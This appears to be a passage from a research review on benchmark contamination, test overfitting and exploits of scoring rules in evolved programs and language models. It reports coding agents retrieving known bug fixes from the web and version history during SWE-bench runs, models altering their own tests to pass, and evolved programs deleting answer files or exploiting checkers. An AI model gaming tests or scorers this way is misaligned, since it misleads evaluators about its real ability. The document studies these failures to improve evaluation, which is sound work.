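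Forecasting questions avoid the effect of prior exposure but do not measure it, because there is no score with exposure to compare against. They also take months to resolve, and a question is useless for testing later models whose training data include the outcome.

### Training with and without the test items

The cleanest comparison is with a second model trained in the same way but without the test items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch, ranging from 34 to 344 million weights. They trained each model on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The evaluation is "generative" because the model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list.

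With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as clean models of the same size, which solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped towards the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to between 0 and 0.04%, so the whole gain came from memorising the text.

A single copy of the test text in the training data greatly lowered the models' loss on that text. For almost all the models, the loss fell below the minimum that Schaeffer and colleagues had estimated for unlimited training on clean data. The likelihood a model assigns to test text can therefore reveal exposure that has not raised its score.

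The number of copies needed probably doesn't carry over to larger models. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, a share that no commercial developer would include by accident. The share seems to matter as well as the number of copies, because further training on fresh text raised the heavily contaminated models' loss on the test set. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more, apparently by overwriting some of what they had memorised.

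Random sampling also reduced how much contamination raised scores. Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 (always take the most likely token) to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination, but cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. When a model is reciting a memorised solution, one wrong token can take it off the memorised text. If each token has a 99% chance of being the memorised one, the model reproduces a 100-token solution in full 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

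Because the clean models could solve almost no MATH problems, these experiments can't tell us how exposure adds to the score of a model that already has some skill. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used larger models, but removed skill from the comparison on purpose:

1. Write programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depends on an arbitrary entry in a private list, so a model can't work it out.
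2. Divide the tasks into two balanced halves, A and B.
3. Fine-tune one copy of a model on the answers to A and another copy on the answers to B, showing each answer 64 times.
4. Test both copies on all the tasks. For each task, subtract the score of the copy that had not seen the answer from the score of the copy that had.

Every task serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Unexposed copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure clearly raised scores in all four combinations of model and programming language, by between 3.2 points (Mistral 7B on database queries) and 10.7 points (Gemma 4 31B on the same queries). Perfect recall would have added 75 points. These figures reflect Singh's procedure more than contamination in general, because the exposure came from fine-tuning, the fine-tuned changes were applied at less than half strength, and only one copy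 was trained for each half.

In Singh's experiment, unlike the MATH study, the gains persisted when the tasks were reworded. Scores rose by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with renamed tables and fields. One likely reason is that a model can reuse a short answer under new wording more easily than a long solution. Singh's tasks also kept the same identifying key in every version, which the model could recognise. The persistent gains fit the earlier finding that training on translated multiple-choice questions raised scores on the English originals. An evaluator who uses altered items on a multiple-choice test may therefore underestimate the effect of exposure.

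### Correcting a score with planted items

Developers can't afford to train every large model twice. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a cheaper method, in which the developer deliberately puts some test items into the training data at known rates. These planted items, together with others known to be absent, show how strongly the model's likelihoods respond to exposure. The developer can then estimate, for each remaining item i, the probability mᵢ that it leaked. If yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the simplest correction gives less weight to items that probably leaked:

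weighted score = Σ(1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ(1 − mᵢ)

A second correction also uses cᵢ, an estimate of the probability that the model would have answered item i correctly without the leak. Wei and colleagues obtain it from another language model's confidence in the right answer, adjusted on clean items:

combined score = (1/n) Σ[mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ]

Suppose 150 of 500 questions leaked, and the model gets 135 of those and 175 of the 350 clean ones right, for a score of 62%. If we know exactly which questions leaked, the weighted score drops them and gives 175/350, or 50%. This is correct if the leaked questions were typical. But if they were hard, and the model would have solved only 30 of them without the leak, the true score is 205/500, or 41%. The combined score can give 41% because it replaces the 135 right answers with an estimate of 30.

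Wei and colleagues tested the method on two models with 8 billion weights from the Hubble suite, only one of which was trained with copies of questions from several benchmarks. They drew many test sets of 500 questions, with 30% of the questions in each leaked, and compared each correction with the clean model's score. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for MMLU questions.

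| Leaked questions | No correction | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Light contamination is hard to detect but distorts the score only slightly. Heavy, random contamination distorts it a lot, and the combined method removes most of that distortion. If only easy questions leaked, both corrections make the score less accurate, because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't be sure that correcting the score will make it more accurate.

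About ten planted items are enough to adjust the leak probabilities, because the adjustment fits only two numbers. Planted Wikipedia passages often work nearly as well as benchmark items. Estimating what the model would have answered without prior exposure takes several hundred items. The method requires the developer's cooperation. Wei and colleagues tested it only on exact copies, so its accuracy for paraphrased or translated items is unknown.

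### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web or read files may find the answers while taking the test. The score it would have got without them is easier to approximate in this case, because an evaluator can block the source and run the same model again.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) examined the logs of search agents on three question-answering benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark, with its answers, on HuggingFace, a site that hosts data sets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, the overall score would change by at most half a point. That can still matter on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the three benchmarks, where Han and colleagues note that a single point can change the ranking. The total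 effect of online copies may be larger, because further tests suggested that HuggingFace was not the only source.

Coding benchmarks built from public projects are more exposed, because the official fix for each bug is online. The fix may also be in the copy of the project given to the model, if its version history (the record of every change to the code) includes changes made after the bug. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, compares ordinary runs with restricted ones. In the restricted runs, the evaluators replaced the version history with a single entry and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages.

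| Model, SWE-bench Pro | Ordinary run | Restricted run | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point. Because the drops vary so much, subtracting the same amount from every model's score can't correct a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 narrowly led GPT-5.4 in ordinary runs (79.2% to 79.0%) but trailed it in restricted ones (71.6% to 75.2%).

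Jain also used a model to review 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs Opus found the fix on the web, and in 9% it searched the version history for it. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the retrieved tasks by itself, blocking access would have lowered its score by about 55 points. Its score fell by only 14, so it could presumably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks. The share of answers that a model looks up can therefore greatly overstate how much looking them up raises its score.

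The restrictions also remove legitimate help, such as online documentation, which may account for some of the 14 points. They don't stop the model from using fixes it memorised in training, so the restricted score may still be too high. The gap also depends on the prompt. Jain's team saw more hacking attempts when they told the model to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the version histories they supply, but Cursor's study used older copies.

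### Releasing a test that models can't easily train on

Measuring exposure would matter less if published tests were useless as training data. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the published text of each question with what a model computes when it reads that text.

Most language models turn each token into sets of numbers called keys and values, which they store and use to generate later tokens. A model needs only these stored numbers and one further set for the last token to begin an answer, but ordinary training needs the words themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one. Under the proposal, a benchmark's builders would run their questions through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the stored numbers, with the answers in plain text. Developers of other models would translate the numbers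 into their own model's format, with a mapping they could reuse for later benchmarks.

This format has considerable drawbacks. Storing the numbers for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, or about 350 megabytes with heavy compression, while the text itself would take less than one megabyte. Translation between models introduces errors that could affect a score as much as contamination does. Outsiders couldn't read the questions to check them for mistakes. The format also suits single questions better than conversations or tasks in which a model acts and sees the results. The paper draws on research on related problems and doesn't test a complete benchmark in this form.

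The questions also probably would not stay secret. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have recovered text from the stored numbers of some models, though the attacks work less well on many newer designs. A simpler method may be to load the numbers into the anchor model and tell it to repeat the question. A determined developer could also keep the numbers fixed and train a model to produce the published answer after them. The proposal would mainly prevent accidental contamination, because web crawls for training text would no longer pick up the questions.

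## Testing evolved and repaired programs on unseen cases

The search that produces an evolved program starts from random code and uses only the training cases, so the program's score can't come from test items in a web crawl. Evolved programs still overfit. But people can read their code, unlike the weights of a neural network, and can often find out how a program fits its training cases and why it fails on others.

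### How evolution fits a list of cases

*Genetic programming* applies evolution by selection to computer programs. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, give a small example in which the task is to find a formula for y from three training cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 |

The intended formula is y = x₁² − x₂. Evolution starts with random programs built from a fixed set of parts, which here could be the two inputs, whole numbers, arithmetic, equality tests and if-then-else. It then repeatedly scores, selects and varies the programs until one makes no errors or the computing budget runs out.

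The program x₁ × x₁ − x₂ passes all three cases. So does a lookup table written as code: if x₁ is 2, return 3; otherwise, if x₁ is 3, return 4; otherwise, return −2. If each operation, input and constant counts as one node, the formula has 5 nodes and the table has 11. Each further case adds 5 nodes to the table, so a table for 100 cases would have 496, while the formula would still have 5.

Evolution may nevertheless find the table before the general rule, because each new branch corrects one case and leaves the others alone. A step towards the general rule may not improve the score until several other parts are in place. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, Rosin (2018) observed this in hill-climbing, a simpler search that changes one program at a time and keeps any change that doesn't lower the score. One task was to count the steps in a Collatz sequence,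 which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. Ordinary hill-climbing kept adding code for particular inputs, and its score on unseen inputs stalled. None of its 30 runs solved the task.

Rosin's method spends a long period exploring programs that score above a threshold, then adopts the best one it has found, rather than taking each small gain as it appears. On the Collatz task, 60% of its runs produced a fully correct program. A typical run passed through a program that repeatedly multiplied by 3 and divided by 4 while counting steps. That rule is wrong, but it is a loop rather than a list of exceptions, and the search could turn it into the right one.

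Programs also grow without fitting the cases any better, which researchers call *bloat*. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, list five theories of why it happens. According to one, code that does nothing protects a program, because a random swap is then more likely to hit the useless part and leave the score intact. The usual remedy for bloat is *parsimony pressure*, which subtracts a penalty for size before selection:

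selection score = score − c × size

If the score is the number of cases passed, the example gives:

| Program | No penalty | c = 0.1 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 5 nodes, passes 3 cases | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Lookup table, 11 nodes, passes 3 | 3 | 1.9 | −3.6 |
| Always answers 3, 1 node, passes 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, selection can't distinguish the formula from the table. A moderate penalty favours the formula, but a heavy one favours a useless constant. Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that the right value of c is hard to choose and depends on the problem.

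A small program can overfit too. A program that prints the second of three numbers passes every median test in which the numbers are in ascending order, and it takes less code than one that finds the median. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite evidence that removing bloat does not necessarily remove overfitting.

### From one data set to three

In the early years of genetic programming, researchers reported a program's score on the cases they had used to evolve it. Gagné and colleagues consider this excusable because the researchers were using toy problems to show that the method worked. For some of these problems, a perfect score even proved the program correct, because the cases covered every possible input. A Boolean multiplexer with six input bits, for example, has only 64. When the cases are only a sample of the possible inputs, researchers need a second data set to estimate how the program will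 perform on new ones.

A run with 1,000 programs and 100 generations scores about 100,000 candidates, and the one with the best training score may simply fit the training cases most closely. Researchers can instead choose a candidate by its score on a validation set, a third set separate from the training and test cases.

Gagné and colleagues tested this in 2006 on six classification tasks, including medical diagnosis, credit approval and spam, with 100 runs per method. They set aside a third of the training cases for validation. In each generation, they used these cases to score only the programs that no other program beat on both size and training error. They also tried a mild parsimony pressure that uses size only to break ties between programs with equal error, so there is no penalty to tune.

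Together, the two methods made the programs much smaller and hardly changed the test error. For breast cancer diagnosis, average size fell from 83 nodes to 6.5, while test error went from 3.4% to 3.3%. For credit approval, average size fell from 175 nodes to 55, while test error went from 29.3% to 29.6%. Computation fell by 45% to 85%, depending on the task.

The validation set probably failed to improve accuracy because it took a third of the cases away from evolution and because the programs chosen on it were partly lucky. On the radar task, the chosen programs misclassified 7.5% of validation cases but 11.0% of test cases. That validation set had only about 100 cases, so a single program's error rate had a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and every run compared many programs. Gagné and colleagues suspect that they were still testing too many candidates against the validation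 set.

In *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Žegklitz and Pošík (2015) compared nine methods on six data sets, with 96 runs each. Several methods changed the training cases in every generation, so that no program could survive for long by fitting particular ones. The most extreme used a single random case per generation. Others set aside half of the training data to choose the final program. Ordinary evolution, which used all the training cases both to evolve programs and to choose the final one, was the best method or among the best on every data set. The table gives median errors for two of them.

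| Method | Artificial clusters, training | Artificial clusters, test | Breast tumours, training | Breast tumours, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolution | 5.4% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| Final program chosen on validation set | 9.5% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Random subset each generation | 9.9% | 9.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| One random case each generation | 30.8% | 31.9% | 31.8% | 31.0% |

Ordinary evolution had almost no gap between training and test error here, so there was little overfitting to reduce. Programs evolved using one case at a time did badly even on the training cases, which suggests that they had too little information to learn from. Žegklitz and Pošík also added a validation set to each of three resampling methods. It helped significantly in one of the 18 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Earlier studies on other data had found that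 resampling worked well, and Žegklitz and Pošík conclude that the benefit depends on the data.

### Lexicase selection

Adding up a program's errors hides which cases it gets right. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector illustrate this with two programs for the formula task:

| Training case | Generalist's error | Specialist's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 103 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,000,000 (penalty for crashing) |
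| 3 | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| Total | 27.5 | 1,000,103.01 |

Selection by total error would always prefer the generalist, even though the specialist may contain something useful. *Lexicase selection* looks at the cases one at a time instead. To choose each parent, it does the following:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the training cases.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
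3. Do the same with the next case, and continue until one program is left. If the cases run out first, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

Lexicase selection chooses the specialist over the other program whenever case 3 comes first, which is a third of the time. On eight benchmark problems, it took 7.9% of parents from the half of the population with the worse total errors, while tournament selection, which compares totals, took 3.3%. Lexicase selection found fewer solutions when the researchers removed the programs with poor totals beforehand, so these specialists seem to help it find solutions.

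Lexicase selection makes it easier to find a program that passes every training case, but that program may not generalise. A program also does best on a case if one of its branches stores the answer to that case.

Running every program on every case is expensive, so a popular variant uses a random sample of the cases in each generation and spends the savings on more generations. In this variant, resampling helps mainly by saving computation. Its weakness is that a sample may omit a rare but important case. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, choose the sample by looking at which programs pass which cases. If the same programs pass two cases, the second adds little, so their method builds a sample of cases that different programs pass. It solved benchmark problems more often than random sampling did, and its samples contained more edge cases.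 (Some other systems evolve the cases as well, as opponents.)

### What counts as a solved problem

The suite that includes the median task has become a standard benchmark for evolving programs. Helmuth and Spector (2026) write in *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award* that its 29 problems come from introductory programming texts. Researchers usually do 100 runs, each with freshly drawn cases, and count a run as a success only if it produces a program with no errors on either the training cases or the larger unseen set.

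This rule is stricter than an average score because a program fails if it gets even one of the 2,000 cases wrong. But a program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 still has a 14% chance of passing 2,000 random cases.

The newer suite, PSB2, leaves a larger gap in the testing of edge cases. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) write in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* that its training set contains the hand-picked edge cases, such as an empty list, while its test set is drawn at random. A program could memorise the answers to those edge cases and fail on similar ones, and the test set might contain no case that reveals this.

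Hernandez and colleagues used PSB2 to compare PushGP, a genetic programming system, with the language model GPT-4o. Between them, the two solved 23 of the 25 tasks when GPT-4o received both a description and examples. PushGP solved fewer tasks with 50 training cases than with 200. So did GPT-4o when its prompt contained only examples, but not when the prompt included a description, which can clarify what the examples leave ambiguous.

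Unseen inputs test whether a program is correct, but not how GPT-4o produced it. Many PSB2 tasks come from public coding sites, and earlier work by the same group found that GPT-4o did best on problems that appear often online. A correct solution that GPT-4o had memorised would pass all 2,000 cases. That is a problem if the score is meant to measure the ability to devise a program, though not for someone who only wants one that works.

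### Deleting code after the search

Another way to improve an evolved program is to shorten it once it passes the training cases. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) repeatedly remove random pieces, keeping the shorter version whenever its behaviour on the training data is unchanged. The method suits PushGP because programs in its language, Push, still run after almost any deletion. Later experiments, such as those in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019), simplify every program before testing it on unseen cases because this significantly raises the share that pass.

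Deleting code that has no effect on the training cases can help on unseen cases, because such code can still act on other inputs. Its effect on those inputs was never tested during selection, so it is more likely to do harm than good.

Across Rosin's 18 tasks, 79.9% of the programs that passed the training cases also passed every test case. This rose to 84.3% for the final, simplified program of each run, and to 100% when he kept only the runs that reached the smallest size for their task. Choosing programs by size uses no held-out data, but it takes many runs to be fairly sure of having found the smallest one.

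One of these successes came from a weaker test than the others, because Rosin relaxed the test's time limit after seeing results. He had evolved programs that sorted lists of up to 201 numbers within a tight limit, but none kept to that limit on test lists of up to 100,001. Under the relaxed limit, one run in 30 succeeded. However, the successful program turned out to be comb sort, a known algorithm, which is separate evidence that it works.

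Simplification did not make Gagné and colleagues' classifiers more accurate, even when it cut their size by over 90%. A likely reason is that no exact rule links a patient's measurements to a diagnosis, so the shortest program is one approximation among many. Rosin's tasks do have an exact rule, and a very short program that passes 200 cases almost certainly implements it.

### GenProg and the student programs

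Program repair begins with a program that people have written and that fails some of its tests. GenProg searches for a patch by genetic programming:

1. Run the tests, and mark the statements that run during failing tests as places to change.
2. Create a population of random patches. Each one deletes marked code or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that the right logic often exists somewhere already.
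3. Score the patches by the tests they pass, then select, recombine and mutate them, until a patch passes every test or time runs out.
4. Remove any edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

Earlier evaluations had mostly judged patches by the tests that guided the search. (GenProg has also exploited faulty checkers, which is gaming rather than overfitting.) Smith and colleagues needed programs with two independent test suites, and found them in a beginners' C course at the University of California, Davis. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short exercises, all of which also appear in Helmuth and Spector's benchmark suite. The instructor had written one test suite from the requirements, with six to nine tests per exercise. The researchers built the other, with six to ten tests per exercise, mostly using KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that make every branch of a reference solution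 run.

The main experiment used the instructor's tests for training and held back the others. GenProg patched 466 of 778 faulty programs so that they passed every training test. The median patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Each exercise had so few held-out tests that a patch passing 75% of them failed about two. TrpAutoRepair, which makes only a single random edit, produced patches with the same median and a mean of 72.1%.

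A patched program may fail held-out tests that the original also failed, so the change in results after patching matters more than the patched program's results alone. For programs that already passed most of their training tests, TrpAutoRepair's patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed, and GenProg's brought little improvement. The paper is inconsistent about GenProg's effect on programs that initially passed fewer training tests. According to a figure caption, the patches broke more tests than they fixed, but according to the text, they did the opposite.

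One patch for the median exercise made the student's program worse. The original program handled five of the six possible orders of three different numbers, but returned nothing when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. This time GenProg trained on the generated tests. Only one of them (2, 0, 1) had a second number smaller than the first, and its answer is the third number. The patched program returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. It passes all six training tests but handles only four of the six orders. With another random seed, GenProg produced a patch that passes the same tests and is correct for every input.

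Smith and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Coverage.** They trained on random subsets containing 25%, 50% or 75% of the tests. Patches built with more tests passed more of the held-out ones. The trend was statistically clear but explained little of the variation between patches.
- **Origin of the tests.** Patches trained on the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than the other way round. Tests that cover every branch of the correct solution can easily miss a wrong branch in a student's program.
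- **Patch size.** Removing unneeded edits made no detectable difference to overfitting. A single edit can be enough to overfit, as TrpAutoRepair's results also suggest.
- **Voting.** Combining at least three GenProg patches for the same fault by majority vote did not help, because the patches were too alike.

The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each attempt they learned how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not what the tests were. Many of their final versions failed held-out tests, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant. The students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so these results don't indicate how the tools would compare with professionals.

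### Repairs by language models

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, published an updated version of their 2025 study, which asked whether the cure was still worse than the disease. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A bug report seldom comes with a test, so repair systems often have a language model write one. The experiment had three stages:

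1. A language model writes a patch from the report and the existing code.
2. The same model writes a test from the same material, without seeing the patch.
3. If the patch fails the test, the model receives the error logs and revises the patch or the test, up to 15 times.

The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not used as a target. They counted a patch as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed any of the project's tests.

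| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, overfitted | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed only after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, overfitted | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All passing patches, overfitted | 25.5% | 35.9% |

In one task, the web framework Django displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The generated test checked one simple value. After refinement, the patch converted values to JSON and showed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests, which included a value that JSON can't represent and that Django was supposed to display unchanged.

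A pass after refinement was much weaker evidence that a patch was right than a pass at the first attempt. With Claude, 78% of the patches that passed at once were right, compared with 36% of those that needed refinement. Some of this difference must come from the tasks, since the ones that needed refinement were probably harder or had worse tests. In four of Claude's 22 passes after refinement, the model had also changed the test, which the procedure allowed. Hiding the test and reporting only whether the patch had passed didn't solve the problem, since 13 of the 18 patches that then passed were still overfitted.

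Ahmed and colleagues call test overfitting a clear problem and warn against relying too much on tests, but their figures suggest that repair by language models does less harm than GenProg's patches did. The evidence from refinement alone is weak. Refinement with Claude solved seven more tasks and broke two correct patches. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The first patches are better evidence. Of the 229 that passed the generated test, 179 fixed a problem in the original code without breaking the existing behaviour that the hidden tests checked. By contrast, GenProg's patches to fairly good programs often broke as much as they fixed.

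The overfitting rates could be too high or too low. OpenAI later found that some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct fixes, which would make the rates too high. If the models had memorised official fixes from their training data, the rates would be too low for new tasks. Ahmed and colleagues didn't check for this, and they didn't separate bad patches from bad generated tests.

They tested what would happen if the generated tests were perfect by letting the models refine their patches against the project's official tests for each fix. Claude solved only 14 more tasks. Of the patches that passed the official tests, 5.8% for Claude and 11.3% for GPT-4o still broke something that had worked before. Both models are old, but *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports that overfitted patches are also frequent with newer models, including GPT-5, and can pass all the tests that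 a project's developers wrote.

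## Detecting exploits of the scoring rule

New tests exposed the overfitted patches because those patches fitted particular inputs. But GenProg has produced a repair that no new input could expose. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed every test because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

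Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) include this case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, among 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Testing the program on more lists would not have changed its score, because it gave the same output for every input. To catch the exploit, the checker must also compare the contents of the output with those of the input. The comparison has to count repeats, or it would accept 1, 3 as a sorted version of 3, 1, 3. An output that is in order and contains the same numbers the same number of times as the input must be the correctly sorted list.

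A short formula separates what new cases detect from what a new scorer detects. Call the scorer used in training p and an independent second scorer q, both running from 0 to 1. Let A_p be the average training score under p, and let E_p and E_q be the scores on new cases under each scorer. Then

A_p − E_q = (A_p − E_p) + (E_p − E_q)

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which comes from answers tied to the old cases. The second is a *scorer gap*, which comes from behaviour that earns credit under p but not under q. The lookup table of medians has only a generalisation gap. For the program that returns an empty list, the first bracket is 0 and the second is close to 1. An evaluator can look for a scorer gap by running q on the model's existing outputs, without collecting new cases.

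### Deleted files, falling creatures and a force of zero

Other program-repair experiments in the collection compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring code gave it and all the others full marks because the files were missing. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the programs, which were clearly still broken.

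Rerunning the winners in a clean environment, against a copy of the targets that no candidate could alter, would have provided an independent measurement. New cases would have exposed the candidates that merely benefited from the deletion, but the program responsible could have deleted the new files too if it had access to them.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored their walking by average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims had to let each creature lose its initial potential energy before he began measuring.

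Measuring average speed over a longer trial would have distinguished the creatures that fell over from those that walked. If a fall carries a creature 5 metres, its average speed is 0.5 metres per second over a ten-second trial, but only 0.05 over a hundred seconds. A creature that walks at 0.5 metres per second has the same average in both trials. Testing the creatures on other patches of flat ground would not have detected the exploit, because they would have fallen over there as well.

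In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums attached to the cable and scored better for lower mechanical stress. Evolution found nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, which made Feldt suspicious because the problem was supposed to be hard. The controllers even coped with simulated heavy bombers, so testing on a wider range of aircraft did not reveal the fault. Forces too large for the computer's number format had overflowed to zero, which gave the controllers perfect scores for forces that would have wrecked the plane.

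Conservation of energy provides an independent check on the recorded force. A plane of 20,000 kilograms landing at 60 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 20,000 × 60², or 36 million joules. Stopping it within 100 metres takes an average braking force of at least 360,000 newtons, so a recorded force of zero must be wrong. Repeating the calculation in a larger number format would also have exposed the error.

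### Holding back a scorer

In all four cases, people found the exploit because a result looked too good or because they examined what the programs did. A developer can prepare for such exploits by setting a second scorer aside from the start:

1. Write down what a user of the finished system needs, and build the second measure from that. A measure adapted from the first scorer is likely to inherit its mistakes.
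2. Compute it by a different route where possible, with other code, other data or other people.
3. Keep it out of training and selection. It must not help to choose among models, decide when to stop, or adjust the first scorer.
4. Save the model at several stages of optimisation, such as every tenth generation or every thousand training steps.
5. Score all the saved models with both measures on the same new cases, and plot both scores against the amount of optimisation.
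6. Read the outputs on which the two measures disagree most.

If both curves rise together, there is no sign of an exploit. If the first keeps rising while the second levels off, further optimisation is improving the score but not the result. If the second falls, further optimisation is probably making the result worse. A sudden jump in the first curve alone, like the one after the target files disappeared, suggests that the search has just found a loophole.

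A developer who stops training when the second measure peaks has used that measure to select the model. The final estimate should therefore come from fresh cases and, after many such rounds, from another scorer as well.

### Proxy and gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these curves for language models. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Collecting enough human choices to draw accurate curves would have been very expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion weights instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a proxy and scored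 its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

One way of optimising was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a number that is 0 when the optimised model gives answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n it is

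KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses the best-of-n formula with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

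| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these constants, sampling far beyond the peak would take too much compute. Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences much more easily, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare it with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needs more KL to make the same progress. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

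The proxy score usually kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Some distance between the curves is normal even without an exploit. If the proxy is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Choosing answers by such a proxy still improves them, but by less than the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Held-out pairs from the original model wouldn't reveal this, because they contain few answers that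 long.

Larger proxies and more training pairs gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, a standard safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. Quality again rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. The second scorer was GPT-4, which compared the models' answers with human-written ones. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

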